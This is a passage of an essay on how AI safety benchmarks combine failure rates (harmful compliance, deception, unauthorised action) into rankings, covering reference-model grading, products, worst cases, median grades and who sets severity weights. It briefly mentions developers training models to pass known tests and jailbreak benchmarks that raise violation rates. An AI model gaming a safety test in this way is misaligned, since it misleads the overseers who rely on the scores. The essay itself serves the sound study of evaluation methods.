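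A developer could likewise train a model to behave well on a known safety test without making it any safer elsewhere. But Gordienko and colleagues keep the set of competing models fixed, so they leave out the type of manipulation that win rates are most vulnerable to. A developer who cannot cheat on 22 tasks may still be able to change the ranking by releasing a weaker version of its own model. Win rates also resist cheating by ignoring the size of improvements, real or fake. Keeping the test questions secret addresses cheating more directly and lets the scorer keep the size of the gaps.

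### Grading against a reference model

A scorer can also compare every model with one reference model. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, does this. It tests chatbots with prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons lists more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private. Stanford HAI cites AILuminate's grades as evidence on the safety of frontier models.

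Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how the grades work. An evaluator, made up of several AI models, decides whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The scorer divides the model's percentage of violations by the reference's:

| Grade | Violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent of responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
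| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

The reference uses the higher violation rate of the two safest "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. As small open models improve, the reference should become stricter for everyone.

#### How the reference affects the order

On harmful compliance alone, A fails at 1 percent, B at 4 and C at 10. Against a reference of 9 percent, A and B both receive Very Good and C receives Good. If better open models bring the reference down to 4 percent, A keeps its grade, B drops to Good and C to Fair. A and B were tied and now A is ahead, although neither has changed. This violates independence of irrelevant scores, but only mildly. Both models' rates are divided by the same number, so a new reference can create or remove a tie but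 never reverse the order.

Reversals become possible if a scorer divides each criterion by the reference's rate on it and then adds the ratios. The table does this with each of the three models as the reference:

| Reference | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 6.33 | 11.17 | A, B, C |
| B | 3.75 | 3.00 | 4.75 | B, A, C |
| C | 3.60 | 4.90 | 3.00 | C, A, B |

With these figures, whichever model serves as the reference comes out safest. The reference's failure rates act as weights, so a criterion on which it rarely fails counts heavily. AILuminate avoids this in its overall grade because it pools all the responses and divides once, by the reference's overall rate. The number of prompts in each category then determines its weight.

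The choice of reference still greatly affects the grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, a grade of Very Good, which means it had at most half as many violations as the reference. If the reference had been the better of the two accessible models instead of the worse, the reference's violation rate would have been at most half as high. A model that matched the actual reference would then have received Fair or Poor instead of Good.

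#### What cancels out and what does not

Ghosh and colleagues defend relative grades by arguing that the evaluator makes the same kinds of mistakes with the reference as with every other model. They designed the evaluator to miss few violations, so it often flags harmless responses.

The defence works fully for missed violations if the evaluator misses the same share of violations for every model, but false alarms cancel only partly. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 5 percent of harmless responses. A model with a true violation rate of 1 percent would record 5.95 percent, and a reference with a true rate of 4 percent would record 8.8 percent. The true ratio is 0.25, which earns Very Good, but the recorded ratio is 0.68, which earns Good. With this many false alarms, no model could earn Excellent, which has an absolute limit of 0.1 percent.

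A relative grade also cannot measure how safe models are in general. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, sets the limits between grades at 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 percent. These limits imply a reference rate of about 15.4 percent, and a model close to that rate, breaking the rules in 15 percent of its responses, receives Good. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a model is free of risk.

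To measure the effect of an attack, a tester has to keep the reference fixed. MLCommons plots results with and without jailbreak attempts against the same limits, and 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack. If the attack had tripled every model's violations and the scorer had recalculated the reference under attack, every ratio would have stayed the same and the grades would not have shown the loss of safety.

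### Other models as evidence about the test

The best argument for relative scoring is that a scorer often does not know how hard a test is. A model might have a deception rate of 30 percent because it is unusually dishonest, or because the tester wrote unusually tempting situations. Other models' results help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and Hardt observe that a plain average rewards progress more on tasks where progress is easier, even if all the scores are percentages.

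Under the plain sum, switching to a milder deception test moved A from last place to first. Dividing by C's rates gives the same order with either test, because A deceives 1.5 times as often as C on both. Dividing by a reference model's rates removes the effect of difficulty completely if a harder test raises every model's rate in the same proportion, and partly if the proportions are only roughly equal.

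This argument is compatible with independence of irrelevant scores. That condition applies once the scorer has settled what the scores mean, and results from other models can help settle that. C's results may therefore be good evidence about the scale on which to compare A and B, even though C's safety does not affect theirs. Similarly, a teacher may use the whole class's marks to judge how hard a new exam was, but would not normally change the order of two pupils because a third had joined the class.

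But the evidence has to support the adjustment. When E joins the test and complies with all the harmful requests, it shows that a model without working safeguards will answer them, so A's 1 percent rate probably reflects restraint rather than an inability to help. That is a reason to take A's lead over C on harmful compliance seriously, but rescaling by the best and worst scores reduces that lead to almost nothing. The method gives the wrong result because it relies on the two most extreme models, and an extreme score may result more from how a model's developers built it than from the test.

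A narrow range is ambiguous too. The three models' rates of unauthorised action differ by only 1.5 points, which may be because the test is too easy to separate them or because all three behave well. Stretching the range makes sense if the test is too easy, but exaggerates a small difference if the models all behave well. Either way, the range doesn't measure how much harm an unauthorised action does.

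A scorer can use other models as evidence without letting new models change the order of existing ones, by choosing a panel of reference models and freezing their results. Suppose A, B and C form the panel. Their average rates are 5 percent for harmful compliance, 20 percent for deception and about 1.17 percent for unauthorised action. Dividing each model's rates by these averages and adding the results gives 2.56 for A, 3.01 for B and 3.43 for C, and adding E to the comparison doesn't change these totals. If the scorer recalculates the averages with E included, the order reverses to C, B, A. With a frozen panel, the scorer reruns the panel only when the test changes, and publishes the old and new reference rates so readers can see whether a model's score moved because of the model or the scale.

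## Sums, products, worst cases and grades

A frozen reference panel sets the scale for each kind of failure, but the scorer still needs a formula to combine the rates into one result. If scores are comparable across criteria, many formulas satisfy Arrow's other conditions. In Okasha's words, we escape Arrow's predicament, where no rule is acceptable, "only to enter Kuhn's", where too many are.

Okasha thinks a scorer can respond either by looking for further conditions that leave only one rule or by accepting that two reasonable scorers may use different rules and get different rankings. Most benchmark designers do neither. Gordienko and colleagues note that they usually average the scores, a practice Rofin and colleagues attribute to "unspoken utilitarian principles".

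The choice of formula changes the winner among the three models:

| Formula | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of failure rates | 32 | 16 | 30.5 | B, C, A |
| Highest failure rate | 30 | 10 | 20 | B, C, A |
| Product of failure rates | 30 | 80 | 100 | A, B, C |
| Product of pass rates | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.716 | B, C, A |

All four formulas give a complete order for any table of rates, and each model's score depends only on its own results. A model that fails less often than another on every criterion ranks above it, and no single criterion decides every comparison. Arrow's conditions therefore give no reason to prefer one formula over another.

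### Multiplying failures or multiplying passes

A's 1 percent failure rate on harmful compliance is the same result as a 99 percent pass rate, yet A comes first if the scorer multiplies failure rates and last if the scorer multiplies pass rates. Sums and worst cases give the same ranking either way, because a model's three pass rates always add up to 300 minus its total failure rate, and its lowest pass rate is on the same criterion as its highest failure rate.

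Products depend on proportional differences, and a difference that is large relative to a failure rate can be tiny relative to a pass rate. B's rate of harmful compliance is four times A's, but its pass rate is only 3 percent lower. On deception, B's failure rate is a third of A's and its pass rate is 29 percent higher. Deception is therefore the largest difference between the two models when the scorer multiplies pass rates, but not when the scorer multiplies failure rates.

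The two products also measure different things. Suppose a model faces one trial of each kind and its failures are independent. The product of its pass rates is the chance that it passes all three trials, which is 69 percent for A, 85 for B and 72 for C. The product of its failure rates is the chance that it fails all three, which is 30 in a million for A, 80 for B and 100 for C. The product of pass rates is the better measure because a lie, a harmful answer and an unauthorised action can each do damage alone. The product of failure rates would matter if harm occurred only when all three failures coincided, as in an accident that requires several safeguards to break down together.

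At low failure rates, multiplying pass rates gives nearly the same result as adding failure rates. The chance of at least one failure in the three trials is 31.4 percent for A, 15.3 percent for B and 28.4 percent for C, slightly below the sums of their failure rates because a run with two failures counts only once. A scorer who prefers the product to the sum has to assume that a second failure in the same run does no further harm.

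Designers of other indices have good reasons to multiply scores. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list three advantages of the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. Changes of unit affect it less than they affect an ordinary average, further gains on one indicator earn less and less credit, and uneven results lower the score. Their example is the Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income.

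Those indicators measure good things, and the last advantage becomes a drawback when the scores measure failures. Rates of 10 and 10 percent add up to 20, as do rates of 19 and 1 percent, but the first pair has a product of 100 and the second a product of 19. Choosing the lowest product therefore rewards unevenness. A comes first because its two rates of 1 percent make up for deceiving users in 30 percent of trials. Multiplying pass rates instead penalises unevenness, as the index designers intended.

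The choice of formula sometimes makes little difference. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares ways of prompting a model on tests of moral reasoning and safety. It combines two scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises a gap between them more than the geometric mean does. It also reports the ranking under three other formulas, including the ordinary and geometric means. The top three strategies were the same each time, and no strategy moved by more than one place.

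The ranking of the three invented models is less stable. The harmonic mean of their pass rates gives the order B, C, A, but the harmonic mean of their failure rates is 1.40 for C, 1.48 for A and 3.53 for B. This puts C first, which none of the four formulas in the table does. Scorers can recalculate a ranking under several formulas with little effort, and the results would show readers how much the published order depends on the formula.

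### When only products are left

The best argument for multiplying failure rates is that the models' ranking stays the same if a milder test or an imperfect grader multiplies every model's rate on a criterion by the same unknown factor. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) proves that when each criterion has its own ratio scale and all scores are above zero, the only continuous rules with this property that satisfy weak Pareto are weighted products. These rules raise each score to a power before multiplying.

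Suppose a scorer judges that halving model A's rate of harmful compliance would exactly make up for a 50 percent rise in its deception rate. On separate ratio scales, multiplying each criterion by its own factor preserves all the meaningful information, and it can turn A's rates into any other rates above zero. The same trade must therefore be fair for every model with rates above zero, however high or low they are. Only weighted products keep the exchange rate between proportional changes constant in this way. Here, harmful compliance would have a power of about 0.58 if deception had a power of 1.

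The theorem doesn't determine the powers, which work in a product as severity weights do in a sum. A scorer who uses equal powers assumes that halving one failure rate is worth as much as halving any other. If the scorer squares the deception rates, the products become 900 for A, 800 for B and 2,000 for C, and B replaces A in first place.

*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) applies social choice theory to environmental indices, which often combine measurements in unrelated units. Products suit such indices if every measurement is positive. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of Weymark and Tsui's result that, when scores may also be negative, the only rule left is to follow a single criterion. Changes in failure rates can be negative, unlike the rates themselves. A scorer who ranked models by how much each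 had improved since last year, and still treated every criterion as having its own arbitrary unit, therefore couldn't use weighted products either.

#### The ceiling at 100 percent

Failure rates can't exceed 100 percent, but the theorem covers scores of any size. Multiplying A's deception rate by four, for example, would give an impossible 120 percent. This limit doesn't allow any other formulas, because a scorer can always shrink two sets of rates enough to apply the argument about fair trades without exceeding 100 percent.

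The 100 percent ceiling on failure rates weakens the case for treating them as a ratio scale. Pass rates also have a natural zero, at 100 percent failure, so a scorer could treat them as the ratio scale instead, and the theorem would then support products of pass rates. To keep the ranking unchanged when either failure rates or pass rates are rescaled, a scorer would have to give one criterion all the weight, because no other weighted product of failure rates always gives the same ranking as a weighted product of pass rates.

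The choice of form depends on what the tester doesn't know. Multiplying failure rates makes sense if the rates are wrong by an unknown factor. Once the tester has measured the grader's errors and corrected for them, the main reason to multiply disappears.

#### A single zero

Suppose a retest finds no unauthorised actions by C. Its product becomes 10 × 20 × 0 = 0, which puts it first. C would stay first even if it complied with every harmful request and deceived users in every trial. Two models with one zero each would tie, even if one did better on both other criteria.

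This explains another part of Weymark and Tsui's result. Strong Pareto requires a rule to rank one model ahead of another if the first does better on at least one criterion and no worse on any. If scores can be zero, no continuous rule for separate ratio scales satisfies strong Pareto.

Since the true rate may not be zero, a scorer might replace the zero with a small number. Using half a failure in 1,000 trials, or 0.05 percent, gives C a product of 10 and puts it first. A more cautious scorer might use 0.3 percent, since a model with that rate can still show no failures in 1,000 trials. That gives C a product of 60 and puts it behind A. The order of A and C would then depend on a number nobody had measured. The problem is worst for rare and serious failures, because zeros are most common there.

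### Conditions that select a sum

Economists have followed Okasha's other suggestion by looking for conditions that leave only one rule. Blackorby and Bossert collect several of these results. The table restates them with criteria in place of people, and each row assumes strong Pareto and at least three criteria.

| What is comparable across criteria | Further conditions | Rule that remains |
|---|---|---|
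| Levels and units | Anonymity, separability, continuity | Sum |
| Levels only | Anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Worst case, with ties settled by the next-worst score, and so on |
| Units, with a shared zero | Anonymity, separability, continuity | Sum of scores raised to a power |

Okasha doubts that the conditions that justify using sums or worst cases can be defended for criteria of theory choice. When the criteria are kinds of failure, some of these conditions are much easier to defend than others.

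Anonymity requires that swapping a model's scores on two criteria make no difference to its overall rating. A model that complied with 30 percent of harmful requests and deceived users in 1 percent of trials would have to be rated as safe as A, which complied with 1 percent and deceived users in 30 percent. Anonymity is a natural requirement for people, who have a claim to equal treatment, but kinds of failure have no such claim.

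A weaker condition with the same name is harmless. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) exchanges the criteria together with their weights, so its condition requires only that the order of the columns in a table not matter.

Separability requires that when two models score the same on a criterion, their order does not depend on what that shared score is. If two models have the same deception rate, for example, their order must not depend on whether that rate is 1 percent or 50. This is reasonable if each kind of failure causes harm independently of the others. But a model that deceives users may also hide its unauthorised actions, which makes those actions harder to reverse. A scorer who worries about this can add concealed unauthorised actions as a separate criterion, and then apply separability to the longer list of criteria.

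Continuity rules out giving one criterion absolute priority. This condition is easier to defend for test results than for people's welfare, because sampling error on the top criterion could decide a ranking that gave it absolute priority.

Minimal equity rules out only an extreme preference for unevenness. It requires at least one case in which a more even pair of scores is no worse than a less even pair, all else being equal. Most formulas, including the sum, meet this condition, so it does little to narrow the choice.

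Without anonymity, the scorer has to supply weights for the sum. The best reason to use a sum is that harms from separate incidents add up. If 100 people act on a false answer and 10 others lose files, the total damage is the harm to the first group plus the harm to the second. Adding the rates also assumes that a rise in any one rate from 1 to 2 percent matters as much as a rise from 29 to 30 percent.

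A total depends, too, on how many opportunities for each failure the scorer assumes. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about combining harmful compliance with over-refusal. Suppose a cautious model refuses 20 percent of harmless requests and complies with 1 percent of harmful ones, while a permissive model refuses 2 percent of harmless requests and complies with 10 percent of harmful ones:

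| Share of requests that are harmful | Errors by the cautious model | Errors by the permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18.1 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.9 percent | 9.2 percent |

Neither row gives the true safety of the two models in general. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* therefore reports eight families of results separately and treats any combined score as a proposal that is meant for one use and needs its own justification.

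### From sums to worst cases

The last row in the table of conditions allows a scorer to raise every rate to the same power before adding. The choice of power connects the sum to the other formulas:

| Power | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 902 | 120 | 500.25 | B, C, A |
| 1 (plain sum) | 32 | 16 | 30.5 | B, C, A |
| 0.5 | 7.48 | 6.58 | 8.34 | B, A, C |
| 0.1 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.54 | A, B, C |

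As the power rises, the highest failure rate dominates, and the ranking approaches the worst-case ranking. As the power falls towards zero, the ranking approaches the one given by the product of failure rates. Choosing among these formulas therefore largely means judging whether each additional failure does more or less harm as failures become common.

Users who often catch a model lying may stop believing it, so later lies do less damage. That would support a power below 1. A power above 1 makes sense if failures overwhelm the staff who correct them, because each additional failure then does more damage. If a scorer has no evidence on whether the damage per failure rises or falls, a power of 1 is a sensible default because it counts every failure equally.

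The worst case is the extreme of this family, and the best reason to use it is that a system may face an attacker. An attacker who can choose which weakness to exploit will look for the largest, so strong results elsewhere offer little protection. But an attacker would also care how much damage each weakness allows, which a failure rate does not measure.

Ranking by the highest rate also gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the hardest test. All three models have their highest rate on deception, so ranking by worst case gives the same order as ranking by deception alone. With the milder deception test, the highest rates become 3 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, and A again moves from last place to first.

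A worst-case rule works better when the scores already measure severity. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical answers on six categories of risky language. Each grade runs from 0, for no potential harm, to 5, for advice that could threaten a patient's life if followed without supervision. An answer's overall risk is its highest grade.

The grades are ordinal, so the framework takes the highest instead of adding them. This requires only that a 4 mean the same in every category, and here it always means serious or lasting harm. An answer with a single 4 gets the same result as one with a 4 and five 3s, so the framework also reports how many categories of risk are present.

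### Grades in a common language

Another way to make criteria comparable is to grade them all on one scale, with words such as "excellent" and "poor". Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, propose this for voters and judges. They interpret Arrow's theorem as showing that a group without a common language can't reach consistent decisions. In their method, majority judgment, each judge grades every competitor, and each competitor's overall grade is the median, or middle, of the grades it received. They tested it in 2006 at a competition near Bordeaux, where 60 judges graded 1,247 wines.

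Boyer-Kassem applies the method to criteria for choosing between scientific theories, and it can be applied to safety tests in the same way. Suppose a failure rate of up to 1 percent is excellent, up to 5 percent is good, up to 15 percent is fair and anything higher is poor:

| Grade | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Excellent | Good | Fair |
| Deception | Poor | Fair | Poor |
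| Unauthorised action | Excellent | Good | Excellent |
| Median | Excellent | Good | Fair |

The order is A, B, C. Each model's overall grade depends only on its own results, and no single criterion always determines the outcome. The method isn't subject to Arrow's theorem because grades, unlike ranks, have the same meaning on every criterion.

#### Why the median

A scorer could instead assign points to grades, such as 10 for excellent and 7 for very good, and average them. Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules, including this one, meet a list of basic conditions similar to Arrow's. He objects that the points have no basis beyond the scorer's decision and that a single mistaken grade always affects an average.

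The median is harder to shift. Balinski and Laraki, who were concerned with dishonest judges, proved that the only methods safe from a certain kind of exaggeration are those that always pick the grade in a fixed position, such as the middle. Under these methods, a judge whose grade is already above the overall result can't raise the result by giving a higher one.

Boyer-Kassem turns this into a condition about errors. If X ranks at least as high as Y overall, errors on a criterion where Y has the higher grade should not raise Y's overall grade or lower X's. No rule that meets the basic conditions can satisfy this for every pair. Majority judgment is the only such rule that satisfies it for polarised pairs, where the higher one option's grade is on a criterion, the lower the other's is.

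Tests contain mistakes, and developers can train a model to pass a particular test, although tests don't exaggerate strategically as voters can. A's median grade would be excellent whatever the deception test recorded, so a fault in that test couldn't change it.

The same fact is the main objection to using the median for safety. If A really deceived users in every trial, its median grade would still be excellent. Among many voters, one extreme opinion should perhaps have little influence, but an extreme result on one safety test may be the most important one to report. The problem doesn't go away with more criteria. MLCommons grades systems on 12 hazard categories. It doesn't take the median of those grades, but if it did, a system with seven excellent grades and five poor ones would be excellent overall. Balinski and Laraki use the lower of the two middle grades when the number is even,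 and here both are excellent.

#### Where the limits fall

With grades, the scorer doesn't have to say how far apart "good" and "excellent" are, but still has to decide where each grade begins. If the limit for "excellent" drops from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, both of A's excellent grades become good, and A ties with B. To break the tie, Balinski and Laraki remove one median grade from each model and compare the medians of what remains. A is left with good and poor, and B with good and fair. The lower of two grades counts as their median, so B ranks ahead with fair against A's poor.

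A small change in the results can have the same effect. With the original limits, one more harmful answer from A in 1,000 trials would raise its rate to 1.1 percent and lower its grade for harmful compliance to good. Its median would then also be good, and B would win the tie-break. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that two scales with the same number of grades can produce different rankings.

The example also applies the same limits to all three criteria, so a 4 percent rate of harmful compliance gets the same grade as a 4 percent rate of deception. A scorer who considers unauthorised action more serious could make the limits for that criterion ten times stricter. A would then get a grade of fair on it, B poor and C good, and all three models would have a median grade of fair. Setting the limits therefore requires the same comparison between kinds of failure as choosing weights for a sum.

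The best reason to make the comparison through grades is that people may find it easier. An expert who can't say how many lies are as bad as one deleted file may still be able to say what rate of deleted files would deserve a grade of "poor". Grades can also cover criteria that have no failure rate, such as interpretability.

If several experts grade the models, the scorer must also choose whether to combine the grades by expert first or by criterion first. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, using only "good" and "fair". Taking the median of each scientist's grades for a theory, and then the median of those results, gives one theory a grade of "good" and the other "fair". Taking the median for each criterion first reverses the two results with the same 18 grades.

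Boyer-Kassem generally prefers to combine each scientist's grades first, because scientists may understand a criterion such as simplicity differently. Combining the group's grades on each criterion first works if everyone uses the same explicit definitions, and it gives the group a shared grade on each criterion that it can use to explain its decision. A safety index that defines its criteria in advance and publishes a grade for each has good reason to start by combining its experts' grades on each criterion.

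## Who sets the severity weights, and how exact must they be?

Severity weights in a sum, like grade boundaries, compare one kind of failure with another. Only their ratios matter, so weights of 7, 1 and 1 for harmful compliance, deception and unauthorised action rank models exactly as 14, 2 and 2 do. These ratios set how much of one failure offsets another. Under 7, 1, 1, a model that cuts its harmful compliance by one percentage point can deceive users seven percentage points more often and keep the same total.

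Equal weights also set an exchange rate of one to one. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of how securely models write code, counts a medium-severity flaw once, a high-severity one twice and a critical one four times. It also gives an unweighted score, in which a critical flaw counts the same as a medium one. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), which scores models on diagnosing plant disease, calls equal weights a "neutral reference regime".

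Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how the tester divides up the criteria. Suppose a tester reports harmful compliance separately for seven policy areas, and each model has the same rate in all seven. Equal weights on the resulting nine criteria give the same totals as weights of 7, 1 and 1 on the original three, and A replaces B as the safest model.

### Three evaluators and another circle

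Any of the three models can come first:

| Evaluator | Weights | A | B | C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7, 1, 1 | 38 | 40 | 90.5 | A, B, C |
| Omar | 1, 1, 1 | 32 | 16 | 30.5 | B, C, A |
| Ruth | 1, 1, 20 | 51 | 54 | 40 | C, A, B |

Ines worries most about harmful answers and Ruth about agents that act without permission. If they and Omar settle each pair by majority vote, Ines and Ruth put A ahead of B, Ines and Omar put B ahead of C, and Omar and Ruth put C ahead of A. This is the same circle the three criteria produced.

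The evaluators agree about every failure rate, and each of them used the full numbers, but only their final orders went into the vote. The evaluators are now the voters in Arrow's theorem, so it applies to any rule that uses only those orders. The shared table of results does not restrict the domain much, because evaluators who disagree about severity can hold any of the six possible orders. For example, weights of 10, 1, 100 give A, C, B; weights of 1, 10, 100 give C, B, A; and weights of 3, 1, 7 give B, A, C.

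The same problem arises when developers train models on human judgements. They usually fit a reward model, which gives each answer one number. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the people judging the answers truly disagree, fitting the model aggregates their preferences as well as producing a statistical estimate.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single score per model can hide a minority's preferences. In its example, 60 percent of users rank six models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. The method behind the LMArena leaderboard estimates one quality score per model from users' choices between pairs of answers. It puts a, b and c on top, so a user from the minority who tries the top three finds only models they dislike.

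Their remedy is a condition called local stability. A ranking meets it if, for every k, no model below the top k is preferred to all of the top k by more than 1/k of users. Here 40 percent of users, more than one third, prefer f to a, b and c, so the ranking fails. The condition protects large minorities well, but it does not help Ines, Omar and Ruth, because every order of A, B and C passes. Whichever two models come first, only one evaluator in three prefers the remaining model to both, which is less than half.

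### Averaging the weights

The evaluators could average their weights instead of voting on the models, but they would first have to choose a scale for the weights. If everyone fixes deception at 1, the three sets stay as they are in the table. If everyone fixes harmful compliance at 1, Ines's weights become 1, 1/7, 1/7, which express the same exchange rates.

| Criterion fixed at 1 | Average weights | A | B | C | Order |
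|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3, 1, 7.33 | 40.3 | 36.7 | 53.7 | B, A, C |
| Harmful compliance | 1, 0.71, 7.05 | 29.5 | 25.2 | 27.8 | B, C, A |

A and C swap ranks although nobody has changed their mind. Ines's weights add up to 9 in the first version and about 1.3 in the second, while Omar's and Ruth's are the same in both. Smaller numbers affect an average less, so Ines, who thinks A is much safer than C, loses influence. Each evaluator has made the criteria comparable, but one evaluator's numbers are still not comparable with another's.

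Requiring each set of weights to add up to 1 is a common convention, and in the example it gives the order B, A, C. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, asks seven groups for weights in this form, including regulators, affected communities and industry. It then weights the groups, partly by expertise, using an exponential formula. A group whose score is three points higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight, so whoever chooses the scale for expertise has a large influence on how much each group counts.

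With the geometric mean, the weights no longer depend on the unit. Their ratio is 1.91 to 1 to 2.71 whichever criterion the evaluators fix, and the order is B, A, C. But the geometric mean can reverse a ranking that every evaluator agrees on. Suppose model X has rates of 1, 20 and 1 percent, and model Y has rates of 2, 10 and 2 percent. One evaluator uses weights of 10, 1 and 1, and another uses 1, 1 and 10. Both get 31 for X and 32 for Y, so both call X safer. The geometric means of their weights are 3.16, 1 and 3.16, which give X about 26.3 and Y about 22.6, so Y ranks as safer.

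Multiplying the evaluators' totals avoids both faults. As with products of failure rates, changing a unit cannot alter the order, and a model with a lower total from every evaluator has a lower product. The order is again B, A, C. Someone must still judge how much each evaluator should count, because with equal exponents a 10 percent rise in Ines's total matters as much as a 10 percent rise in Ruth's.

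### Where a common weight could come from

#### Expected harm

The most direct way to set a weight is by the average harm that one failure causes. Suppose a lie and a harmful answer each cost the people affected $2 on average, counting the many that do no damage. Suppose also that one in ten unauthorised actions goes wrong, and that each one that does costs $400. The average cost of an unauthorised action is then $40, so its weight is 20 times that of a lie, as Ruth thinks. If only one in 200 goes wrong, the average is $2, the same as for a lie, and Omar is right. On this approach, they disagree about a fact that somebody could investigate.

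Many harms have no price, and few have good records, so scorers may turn to experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the next five years. The experts spread their probabilities over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Each level had a definition for several types of harm. Catastrophic, for example, meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

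The definitions of the severity levels treat different kinds of harm as equal. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An average over the levels also has limited meaning as a weight, because one step on the scale can represent a ten-thousandfold difference in harm. The level called "substantial" covers up to 99 casualties, and "severe" covers up to a million deaths. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe and competition 16.6 percent. A scorer who wants weights for failure rates would also have to work out what share of a risk each failure accounts for.

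People agree more readily about which harms are worse than about how much worse. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), yet their median ratings of harmfulness ranged from 2 to 4. If one annotator's ratings are simply double another's, the ratios between harms are the same and the difference does not matter. But if one annotator rates everything two points higher than another, ratings of 1 and 2 become 3 and 4, and the worse harm is no longer rated twice as bad.

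Agreeing on an order of severity does not determine which of A, B and C ranks first. Suppose everyone accepts that an unauthorised action is at least as bad as a harmful answer, and a harmful answer at least as bad as a lie. Three sets of weights for harmful answers, lies and unauthorised actions, respectively, all fit this order but give different winners: (7, 1, 7) puts A first, (1, 1, 1) puts B first, and (1, 1, 20) puts C first.

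#### A mandate

Someone with the authority to decide can set the weights without showing they are correct. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) scores a company's question-answering system on eight criteria, with weights that reflect "organizational risk tolerance". That is reasonable when the company bears most of the consequences. A buyer can also choose weights for its own purchase. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions across countries, lets its readers set the weights.

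A public ranking of AI safety affects people who had no part in making it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that giving groups equal weight, weighting them by population and protecting the worst-off group reflect different moral priorities. When the stakes are high, the choice may need to be justified through public participation or institutions, not just by predictive accuracy. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which models an AI system as a voting rule, leaves the company that controls the system out of the group whose preferences count. There is a good case for excluding developers from setting severity weights too, since a developer that knew the failure rates could propose weights that put its own model first.

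If a sample of the public sets the weights, they will depend somewhat on who is in the sample. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI model were. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent counting combinations of traits, while the content of the requests explained 27 percent. Raters also took immediate physical dangers more seriously than psychological or social harm. If deception mostly causes psychological or social harm, a public vote may give it less weight than its expected harm justifies.

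#### Deliberation

Evaluators often have weights they have never written down. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies reviewers who rate a scientific paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, then give it an overall score. It estimates how the reviewers as a group combine the three ratings into the overall score, and that nearly 16 percent of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined them that way. Reviewers who agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses can still disagree about whether to accept it.

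A panel of safety evaluators could use the same technique to reveal their hidden weights. They should not assume that they combine criteria as a weighted sum. Kitch and Shah prove that fitting a weighted sum to evaluators who judge in some other way can make the less important criterion look like the more important one. They also cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney first, in which 10 of 20 people used cut-offs or other rules that no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

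Once the weights are visible, evaluators can argue about them. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. This can resolve disagreements caused by misread definitions or missing facts. If Ruth learns that most unauthorised actions in the test were harmless, such as opening the wrong folder, she may lower her weight for them from 20 to 5. A shared weight reached this way has better support than an average, because each evaluator has a reason to accept it. But the panel may not agree, and pressing the experts to do so would only hide their disagreement again.

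### Values people refuse to trade

Some evaluators will refuse to set weights at all. They may believe that no reduction in lying can make up for an agent that acts against its user's instructions. Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade off in this way protected or sacred. A scorer who records any finite weight for such an evaluator, even 2,000, misreports that evaluator's view.

A buyer's choice between models can limit the range of the buyer's severity weights, but it doesn't show exact weights. If harmful answers and lies each have a weight of 1, a buyer who picks B over C accepts 1.5 more points of unauthorised action in return for 16 fewer points of harmful answers and lies combined. This shows only that the buyer's weight for unauthorised action is below 10.7, if the buyer has a weight at all. It doesn't commit the buyer to the same trade at other failure rates. The usual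 reply, that choices imply weights whether or not anyone states them, is therefore only partly right, in that a buyer who needs a model has to pick one.

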